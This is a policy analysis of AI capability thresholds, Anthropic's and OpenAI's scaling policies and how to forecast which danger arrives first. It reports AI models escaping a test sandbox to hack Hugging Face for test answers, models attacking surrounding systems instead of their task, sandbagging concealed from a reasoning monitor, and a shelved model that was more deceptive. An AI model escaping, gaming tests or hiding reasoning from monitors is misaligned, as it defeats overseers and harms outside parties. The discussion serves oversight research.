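| Who declares a crossing | The developer or its evaluator | A regulator or public institute | Institutes from several states |
| What follows a breach | Bad publicity | Fines or court orders | Other states may withdraw or retaliate |
| Time to set up | Months | One to five years or more | Probably longer |
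| Who can escape it | Other developers | Developers abroad | States that do not sign, and secret projects |

A national law could set one threshold for everyone. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. They want states to have the power to harmonise, check and enforce developers' commitments. The EU's AI Act already sets a threshold for systemic risk, but it is based on the computing power used to train a model rather than on what the model can do.

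In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky expected companies to experiment first, with industry standards and outside audits to follow. Legislators could then legally require the practices that worked, perhaps from about 2026. This order avoids laws that require tests nobody can run, but it also lets companies shape the rules. Karnofsky thinks companies should eventually face stricter rules than they would choose, and Painter warns governments not to be too influenced by what companies accepted voluntarily.

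The best-known proposal for such a treaty comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit. Otto (2024), in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)*, describes an agreement in which at least the United States and China would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes in the member countries would decide what counts as too close. Work on narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling, could continue. So could work on general systems whose developers showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002%.

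That exemption would be very hard to use. A yearly risk of 0.002% is 1 in 50,000, and a developer relying only on experience would need about 150,000 accident-free system-years to show it with 95% confidence. Nuclear engineers can instead calculate such risks from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable data on how people lose control of an AI system. The treaty would probably either stop all advanced general-purpose training or accept much weaker evidence than is needed to show a risk that low.

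A commenter on Otto's proposal objected that it leaves the crucial detail, when to halt, for the institutes to work out later. Otto acknowledged this and replied that the aim was to outline a solution. Delegating the threshold is reasonable, since a treaty is hard to amend, but the text would at least have to settle what happens when the institutes disagree. Suppose three institutes each have a 70% chance of recognising a real crossing and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are unrelated:

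| Institutes needed to declare a crossing | Chance of catching a real crossing | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 97% | 27% |
| Two of three | 78% | 3% |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three institutes to agree gives every state a veto and would miss most crossings. If any one institute can declare a crossing, a state could use a false declaration to halt its rivals' work, although it would also have to halt its own. Requiring two of three seems the best compromise here, but institutes that use the same tests would make the same mistakes, so the real figures would be less favourable.

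Otto expects the most powerful signatories to have an interest in checking one another's compliance. They would also have an interest in cheating, so they would do well to order chips for verification before they agree on a threshold.

### Drafting faults and their remedies

Vague threshold wording is harmless while models are weak. Google's 2024 framework referred to "significantly enabling" a non-expert, and OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance". Karnofsky points out that a model that fails easy tests is below the threshold on almost any reading of these phrases. Once models pass those tests, different readings lead to different decisions. He proposes pairing each threshold with a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that evaluators could in principle run within about a year. For example, the model might guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon of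 concern. If the model succeeds, the developer should act as though the threshold may well have been crossed. Limit evals are slow and expensive. A model can also pass one without making real attacks more likely, so the developer will sometimes restrict a harmless product.

A clear test can still saturate. METR spent months designing research tasks that occupy skilled people for eight hours, and AI agents soon did about as well as people did in their first two hours. Drafters can add a clause that activates the commitment once the best model scores above 80% and no harder test is ready. This gives the developer a reason to pay for the next test, but the developer may also have to adopt an expensive measure only because test designers are slow. Painter suggests supplementing tests with incident reports and records of how much a company's own researchers use AI. But incident reports arrive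 after something has gone wrong, and outsiders can check usage records only if the company gives them access.

Some promised measures may be impossible to build in time. Painter's example is security strong enough to keep states from stealing a model that can automate AI research, and experts disagree about whether anyone can achieve it. Even lower levels of security can overwhelm a small company. Someone told Painter that a start-up of 30 people might have to stop all its research and move everyone to security. A developer that can't build a measure in time is likely to rewrite the promise when the trigger goes off. To avoid this, drafters can set dated milestones for the measures that take a long time to build, and name a cruder one that is already available, such as taking the weights offline. The milestones cost money before anyone knows whether the measure will be necessary, and a model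 whose weights are offline earns nothing. Small companies could share a secure site, but it would be a more attractive target for thieves.

Many developers will hesitate to bind themselves while rivals remain free. The Carnegie Endowment primer therefore allows an escape clause, under which a company may stop complying if a noncompliant developer is close to building more capable models. The reasoning is that a careful developer that pauses may lose the lead to a careless one. But such clauses can let one breach lead to others. If five developers each have a 10% chance per year of breaking their promises, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and that breach could release the others.

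Painter would make the escape clause uncomfortable to use by requiring a company that invokes it to tell the government and the public that the risk is now intolerably high, and to call for the state to intervene. But such an admission makes lawsuits and regulation more likely, so the company may prefer to argue that it never reached the threshold. Drafters could also let the company escape only the pause, so that it still has to maintain its classifiers and security.

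That argument is easiest to sustain when nobody has the authority to declare a crossing. The draft commitment deals with this by naming an evaluator, setting a deadline and treating silence as agreement. The evaluator also needs funding and access that the developer cannot withdraw after an unwelcome result. This means the developer gives up control over a decision that could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, and one mistaken evaluator could hold up a safe product. A right of appeal would reduce that risk but lengthen the delay. If AI ability doubles every four months, a one-month appeal raises the necessary safety margin from a factor of 5.7 to about 6.7. The developer would then have to act earlier every time to leave room for correcting an occasional mistake.

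## What developers did when thresholds were reached

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had models that reached a threshold in their own policies, or came so close that the company couldn't tell whether they had. Both companies added safeguards, sometimes within weeks, but neither stopped development entirely. Before it reached the thresholds where a pause was most likely, Anthropic withdrew its implied promise to pause.

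### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In September 2023, in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards as its models became more capable, in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 mainly addresses chemical and biological weapons made by people with fairly modest resources and expertise. Version 2.2 allowed the company to keep the weaker ASL-2 safeguards only for a model "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model of uncertain ability therefore needed ASL-3 safeguards, even if nobody could prove it had crossed a threshold.

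By 2025 Anthropic had models that had clearly approached the weapons threshold, but the company could not tell from its tests whether they had passed that threshold. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 for these models as a precaution. The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers. To protect the weights, the company had planned measures such as requiring several people to approve access and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

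Anthropic had published these plans in October 2024, seven months before activation, and later judged the burden on its operations reasonable. Because it had started early, it could act on ambiguous evidence without a long pause.

In the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet.

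The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors also used the company's models without these classifiers for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and that it raised its estimate of the weapons risk, though not above "low". Contractors are easier to identify than members of the public, which probably limited the danger. An outside check when the classifiers were activated might still have found the gap a year sooner.

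### The AI research threshold in early 2026

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic promised to write an "affirmative case" for any model that reached the lower level. This document would identify the main risks from the model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how the company had reduced them.

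On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Staff who use a model every day know a lot about its weaknesses, but they work for the company that would have to face the consequences of a crossing.

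Besides the survey, Anthropic relied on a report on sabotage risks for Opus 4.6, published the same day. It had already promised such a report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 report covered some of what an affirmative case would. Two weeks later, the company replaced both levels with a single threshold close to the old higher one. A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job would no longer trigger anything, and Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case.

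It soon became hard to judge whether a model had crossed the new threshold as well. In April, Anthropic concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had not crossed it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic's staff did not find the model close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers, and the company attributed the model's unusually fast gains to human research.

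When Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already listed what the company planned to do. Anthropic would complete ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, test its models' alignment, and get an outside review of its risk reports. The policy includes security at about SL4, which is meant to stop most routine operations by leading state agencies, only in its recommendations for the whole industry. Meeting the threshold therefore did not require Anthropic to pause or move to SL4, although outside estimates put the company at about SL3.

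### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Ties stricter safeguards to capability thresholds |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Extends the time between tests from three months to six; broadens the escape clause |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold; adds one for help to state weapons programmes |
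| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the implied promise to pause; separates company plans from industry recommendations |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews |
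| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Clarifies what counts as accelerated progress |

Developers revised some promises after having trouble keeping them. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some of them had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Better elicitation makes a test more reliable, but if ability doubles every four months, the longer interval requires a safety margin 1.7 times as wide.

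Version 3.0 was a much larger change. Anthropic removed its commitment to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models only with safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment had implied a pause if the safeguards were late. Anthropic now promises some measures regardless of what competitors do, such as maintaining ASL-3 for the weapons thresholds. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but will not commit to following them alone.

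#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's central argument is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one pauses while others continue, it argues, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would prompt other companies and governments to act. But its ambiguous test results made a weak case for joint action, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that one company could build the strictest safeguards alone, citing RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. It could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

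A pause by one company removes the risk from that company's new models but may add risk by helping less careful rivals take the lead. It makes the world safer only if it removes more risk than it adds, and nobody has measured either amount. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

#### GovAI's analysis and the critics' case

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI, that the old promise was always conditional. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onward, Anthropic could do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

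They consider three options for a company that cannot meet its own standards in time. It can pause and fall behind. It can use the escape clause, but it would then be tempted to argue that its models add little to the existing risk. They prefer the third option, which is to drop the promise and explain why. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so might trigger a pause.

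Williams and Freund were negative about version 3.0 at first but came to see more merit in it, mainly because of two new kinds of document. A roadmap sets out safety goals that Anthropic will grade itself on, and risk reports every three to six months explain the company's decisions and cover some unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was also sceptical at first but found that the August report revealed a good deal that Anthropic did not have to disclose, including some of its mistakes.

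The critics' case is still strong. Many people thought the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. A pause would have been a credible warning because it was costly, whereas admitting an unacceptable risk in a report while defending deployment would probably attract less attention. Williams and Freund add that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. They also worry that rivals will weaken their own promises without becoming more open.

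The change of default may matter more than it appears to. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors lagged. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. As a result, the weaker safeguards now stay in place when nobody can confirm what competitors are doing, whereas the strict ones would have stayed under the old rule.

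The timing also supports the critics. Anthropic announced that it had met the AI research threshold less than nine months after version 3.0. The company had said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. That is more honest than breaking a promise afterwards, but it means nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept its original promise.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

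Anthropic's policy did not require the company's next major restriction. Earlier versions of the policy had mentioned hacking only as a capability under assessment, and version 3.0 removed that mention. When Claude Mythos Preview showed a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, the company had no hacking threshold to apply.

The developer restricted the model anyway, giving selected organisations access so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

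On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Two months is long enough to write many software patches, but installing them everywhere can take years, so many systems probably remained exposed. Because the policy set no threshold, outsiders had no agreed test for when the restriction should end.

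### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI had promised more about hacking than Anthropic had. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". The company must sufficiently reduce the risk from a "High" model before releasing it. For a "Critical" model, it must also sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

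Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes a more specific promise. At Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards, so the promise did not require it to have those standards ready beforehand.

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

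#### From the breach to the release

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased system. Several safety experts told Fortune that the models appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed but noted that the flaws the models used might not meet the requirement to exploit "all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating.

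The company applied the threshold soon afterwards to another model, Astra, which had played no part in the breach:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Described a two-week pause in some training and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
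| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began a phased release, initially to businesses |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI imposed the two-week pause in this training after the Hugging Face breach, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The broadest response was therefore triggered by an incident rather than a capability test. OpenAI added further restrictions after the later finding about Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights.

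OpenAI previously monitored the training and internal uses it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader system in which simple detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A misbehaving agent could therefore act for up to an hour.

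This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If it covers half of a company's use of its models, it adds about 10% overall. Planners rarely have a measured figure for what it takes to keep a safeguard running, and they could use this one instead of a guess in the readiness-date formula.

#### What OpenAI left undone

During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale development under stricter controls, and on 1 September it was still holding back some experiments. This could be read as partly breaking its promise to "halt further development", though the promise was arguably meant to ensure that work took place under adequate controls. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. A few days earlier, Anthropic had concluded that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards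 in its own risk report.

Astra's safeguards improved on those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success, so preventing misuse also depends heavily on the classifiers and monitors that back up those refusals.

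OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after first warning about it. The company may have prepared well or set an easy standard. Outsiders cannot readily tell which, because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran most of the published tests and made the decision. Axios quotes Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom, who considers the pause a legitimate effort but expects market pressure to partly determine how long such efforts last. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, sees the pause as a possible model for giving safety work enough time.

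An earlier dispute gives some reason for caution. In February, after GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity, safety experts accused the company of omitting required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The model had already reached the threshold when the two sides were arguing about what OpenAI had promised.

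### The model OpenAI shelved in September

Four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A capability threshold might not have caught these problems, because such thresholds concern what a model can do, while alignment tests examine what it tends to do.

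On 28 September, the day the news broke, OpenAI proposed a broader rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration. The company was still writing a framework to turn its guidelines into firm practice, and had announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

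OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the reports about GPT-6.1. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, and High for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had therefore been willing to give up a release over poor alignment, but a Critical rating no longer prevented a release if the company judged its safeguards good enough.

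### Did the triggers work?

The triggers led to real safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make developers work urgently on reducing risks. Anthropic credits its policy with the classifiers it built for ASL-3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first one, and some developers have since added classifiers against biological weapons. These companies might have built some of these safeguards anyway, to protect their reputations or satisfy customers, so the policies are probably only partly responsible.

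The promises worked best for measures a company could finish in weeks or months. Anthropic activated classifiers while the evidence was uncertain, and OpenAI extended its monitoring while much of its other work continued. Security against leading states would have required years of preparation or a long pause, and Anthropic moved this measure from its commitments to its recommendations. Companies also took some of their most visible steps without being triggered by a capability threshold. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own judgement, and OpenAI paused training after a breach and shelved a model because it was poorly aligned.

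#### Automatic tripwires or reassessment

In the RAND study on forecasting, Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers that prompt decision-makers to reassess their plans, rather than tripwires that set off a fixed response. For example, if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks, or had substantially automated more than half of AI research, governments should revise plans that assume advanced AI will arrive late. Officials could then account for developments that no one foresaw when the trigger was chosen, such as better defences against hackers.

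Anthropic's experience partly supports this advice. An automatic pause in February 2026 would have depended largely on the opinions of 16 employees. But the people doing a reassessment may have a stake in its outcome. Anthropic reassessed its own policy and removed its most demanding promise. A trigger can instead impose a temporary measure automatically, and an outside body can then decide the longer-term response.

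Anthropic hoped that governments would act as AI crossed capability thresholds, but it found that action did not follow naturally. Some critics argue that company policies drew talent and attention away from direct regulation, such as liability for harm or limits on data centres. Defenders reply that proposals to slow AI directly have made even less progress. California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish safety frameworks or assess catastrophic risks. The company policies had some influence on these rules, which mostly let developers decide what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

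#### Retroactive commitments

Some advocates of a pause propose that developers make retroactive commitments, so that standards don't slip as people get used to more capable AI. A developer would ask what it would have promised several years ago if it had foreseen today's models, and then keep that promise. Someone in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI systems ever deceived their developers or pretended to share their goals. Researchers have since observed behaviour that at least resembles both, and the advocates argue that apparent danger should be enough to justify a pause.

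People can invent whatever past promise suits them, and earlier fears were sometimes excessive. In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, though the model was far weaker than today's chatbots. A commitment based on that fear could have blocked years of mostly harmless products.

Companies' written commitments are a better standard. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, meeting the AI research threshold would probably have required the company to make an affirmative case, bring security to about SL4, and pause until it had done both, unless it used its escape clause. Under the wording Nolan quotes, OpenAI should have halted Astra's development more completely in August.

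A company can learn that an old promise was unwise, so it needs a way to change its promises. It could publish the weaker version a year before that version takes effect, unless an independent reviewer agrees to an earlier date. If Anthropic had done this with version 3.0, its old promise would still have applied when the company announced in November that it had met the threshold.

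## Working out which threshold comes first

The Institute for Security and Technology correctly expected automated AI research to arrive before Security Level 5 (SL5). It gave no date for automated research and wrote only that SL5 would probably come second "on the default path", meaning unless people made an unusual effort to speed up SL5. A planner who trusted this claim could prepare for a period in which developers hold very valuable models that they cannot protect from the most capable states, even without knowing when the period would begin.

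### Why order can matter more than dates

The harm from a new danger often depends less on the year it appears than on whether the defence against it already works. In the readiness-date formula, the harm from exposure depends only on how long after the danger the defence arrives. That harm stays the same if both arrive five years later, but it can disappear if the defence arrives first. If nearly every supplier of synthetic DNA screens its orders before AI can guide an amateur to a biological weapon, that capability will do far less harm, whether it arrives in 2028 or 2040.

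Strong security is much more valuable if it is in place before AI research is automated, because a thief who copies a model that can do research also gains the means to improve it. According to Anthropic's policy, automated AI research could make all the other threats it lists develop very quickly. Karnofsky describes a similar risk with hacking, in which a state that steals one generation of model weights may find the next easier to steal.

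It is safer for people to be able to check reliably what AI agents do before they let those agents work widely without supervision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some reason to expect the opposite order. Astra can attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of the older GPT-5.6 Sol's. This shows what Astra can hide when told to, and in other tests it broke safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, autonomy advanced in this model while one of the main methods of oversight became less reliable.

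Order matters less when defenders can catch up quickly. Karnofsky thinks early cases of AI-assisted fraud might lead banks to improve their detection before losses become very large. A released pathogen or a stolen model leaves no such time to adjust.

### Calculating the order

Suppose thresholds A and B lie at distances a and b from today's level on the same scale of AI progress, and AI advances along that scale at an unknown pace g. AI reaches them after times a/g and b/g, so A comes first whenever a is smaller than b, whatever the pace.

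The distances are uncertain too. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and normally distributed in log terms, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, then

P(A first) = Φ( ln(b/a) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let B be twice as far away as A, and let each standard deviation be 0.3, which means that a typical estimate is wrong by about a third. The fraction is then 0.69 / 0.42, or 1.63, and A comes first with a probability of about 95%.

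The order of two thresholds can be clear even if the pace of progress is uncertain by a factor of ten. Suppose A is three doublings of ability away, B is six, and each doubling could take from 2 to 20 months. A then arrives in six months to five years, and B in one to ten years. These ranges overlap a lot, but the two dates are linked, because a slow pace delays both thresholds and a fast one brings both forward. Treating the dates as unrelated, and the tenfold range as a 90% interval, would give A a 74% chance of coming first, which is too low.

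Sometimes the definitions of two thresholds are enough to show their order. An AI system that can replace a world-leading weapons specialist can presumably also help a science graduate make a known weapon, so the threshold for known weapons should be reached no later than the one for novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had passed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons.

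People can agree on such an order while disagreeing widely about dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions, 2030 among AI experts and 2037 among the public. All three groups would have to expect AI to reach a 50% success rate on those tasks no later than it reaches 80%.

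#### When the pace does not cancel

The calculation is less reliable when the two abilities improve at different rates. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months, whereas METR's January figure for software tasks was 4.3 months. At those rates, AI would reach a hacking threshold two doublings away in about 16 months and a software threshold three doublings away in about 13, so the software threshold would come first despite being more doublings away. AISI's figure predates the large jumps in hacking ability during 2026, so hacking may no longer be improving more slowly than software.

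If A and B have separate paces, A comes first when b/a is greater than B's pace divided by A's. A speed-up that raises both paces by the same proportion still cancels out. If the planner expects the paces to be equal but is unsure of their ratio, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the log of that ratio, the 95% probability in the first example falls to about 85%.

The time needed to build some protections hardly depends on the pace of AI progress. A secure site, for example, might take three years. If the threshold it guards against is four years away at the present pace, the site will be ready a year before the threshold. If AI progress becomes 1.3 times as fast, that lead shrinks to about a month, and if the pace doubles, the threshold comes a year before the site opens.

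The institute's expectation about SL5 was a claim of this type, so it depended on dates more than its wording suggests. Someone who thought automated research was twenty years away had good reason to reject it. The claim was fairly safe for anyone who expected automated research sooner, because SL5 might take five years and the task force had only just begun.

### Why planners still need the gap

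A planner who knows the order knows which danger to prepare for first, but the time between the two crossings is (b − a)/g, which depends on the pace. In the tenfold example, the gap is three doublings, which could take anywhere from six months to five years. A measure that takes a year to prepare, if begun at the first crossing, could be ready four years before the second or six months after it.

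The gap between two thresholds can be short. OpenAI first rated a model High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and first rated one Critical in September, about seven months later. A safeguard with a nine-month lead time would have had to be started before the High rating to be ready for the Critical one. Anyone could have known that High would not come after Critical, but they could not have worked out from the order alone that the safeguard had to be started that early.

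The first crossing provides evidence about the pace. If a planner estimates the distances to A and B as a and b, and A comes t months later, B should follow after another t(b − a)/a months if the pace holds. For example, if B is twice as far away as A and A took 18 months, the best estimate for B is another 18 months. But the same errors that leave the order 95% certain give that second wait an 80% interval of roughly 3 to 44 months, because a small error in either distance can greatly change the difference between them without reversing the order.

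The pace may also change at the first crossing, especially if A is automated AI research. In a small pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute on what might follow from automating AI research, eight experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029 at 20%, and ten superforecasters put it at 8%. METR's later range for Anthropic already extended to a threefold speed-up. If the pace tripled when A was crossed, an expected gap of 18 months would shrink to six. Planners should therefore assume a faster pace than they have observed when calculating lead times for thresholds that come after automated research.

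### Forecast and actual orders

Forecasters usually give dates or probabilities for one threshold at a time. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey that covered several at once. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating in each of four categories by the end of 2025. OpenAI then used four levels: low, medium, high and critical. Epoch AI reports the median answers and the outcomes:

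| Category | Change in rating | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Unknown |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |

The ratings for autonomy and cybersecurity rose before OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, and biology reached High later that year, so the forecasts were right about which changes would come early. The forecasts also gave High persuasion a higher probability than High biology, but that comparison was never resolved because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April. Karnofsky had proposed a test that could help place persuasion in the order. Professional campaigners would use AI, and researchers would compare the cost per changed vote with that of traditional methods.

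Epoch AI thinks the forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts with biology. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. They were probably right, but OpenAI's High threshold also covered help for people with basic training.

These medians are not a forecast of which threshold will be crossed first. If persuasion has a 40% chance of crossing its threshold by the deadline and biology has a 30% chance, the chance that only persuasion crosses could be from 10% to 40%, depending on how the two are correlated. Survey organisers who want to know the order should ask about it directly.

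The same survey offers a cleaner comparison, because respondents also predicted scores on several tests:

| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

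The forecasters ranked five of the six pairs correctly. They expected hacking to finish 26 points behind software, but hacking overtook it. However, the scores were already in the forecast order when the survey began, so someone who assumed the ranking would stay the same would have done equally well. Percentages on different tests are also not on a common scale, so this is weak evidence about real dangers.

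OpenAI's later ratings show that the order can reverse between one level and the next:

| Category | First model rated High | First model rated Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | 2025 | None by November 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| AI self-improvement | November 2026 | None by November 2026 |

Biology came before hacking at the High level but after it at Critical, so whether AI will be dangerous first in biology or in hacking depends on the level of danger meant. OpenAI also defined each level separately and treats models as High in biology as a precaution, so the table partly reflects where the company set its thresholds and how cautious it was about each.

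### Trying to change the order

A planner who expects the danger to arrive before the protection can try to reverse their order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development in his book *Superintelligence*. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues define it as influencing which technologies arrive first, so as to use some to reduce the risks of others. They cite climate policy as a precedent, because governments gave preference to low-emission technologies. The approach works only if people can foresee the effects of technologies and influence their timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. They suggest that governments could use the idea when they set research budgets and regulations.

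The required change can be large. If a defence is six years away and the attack is three, funders would have to double the pace of the defensive work, or regulators would have to halve the pace of the dangerous work, just to make them arrive together. They could also combine smaller changes, since defensive work at 1.5 times its present pace and dangerous work at three quarters of its present pace would both take four years.

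*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk (2023)* contains a model in which speeding up all science also helps defenders. Large organisations have the latest knowledge, and small ones, including possible attackers, get it T years later. If knowledge grows at a yearly rate r, and AI gives small organisations early access to a share x of the knowledge they lack, the ratio of protective to offensive capabilities is proportional to

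1 / (x + (1 − x) / (1 + r)^T).

With a 20-year lag and no early access, raising growth from 3% to 6% raises the ratio from 1.8 to 3.2. If AI opens up half of the missing knowledge, the ratio rises only from 1.3 to 1.5. Faster science still helps in the model, but much less once AI shares advanced knowledge widely. The ratio counts what defenders know how to do, which can be far ahead of what they have installed.

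#### Dual use and slow installation

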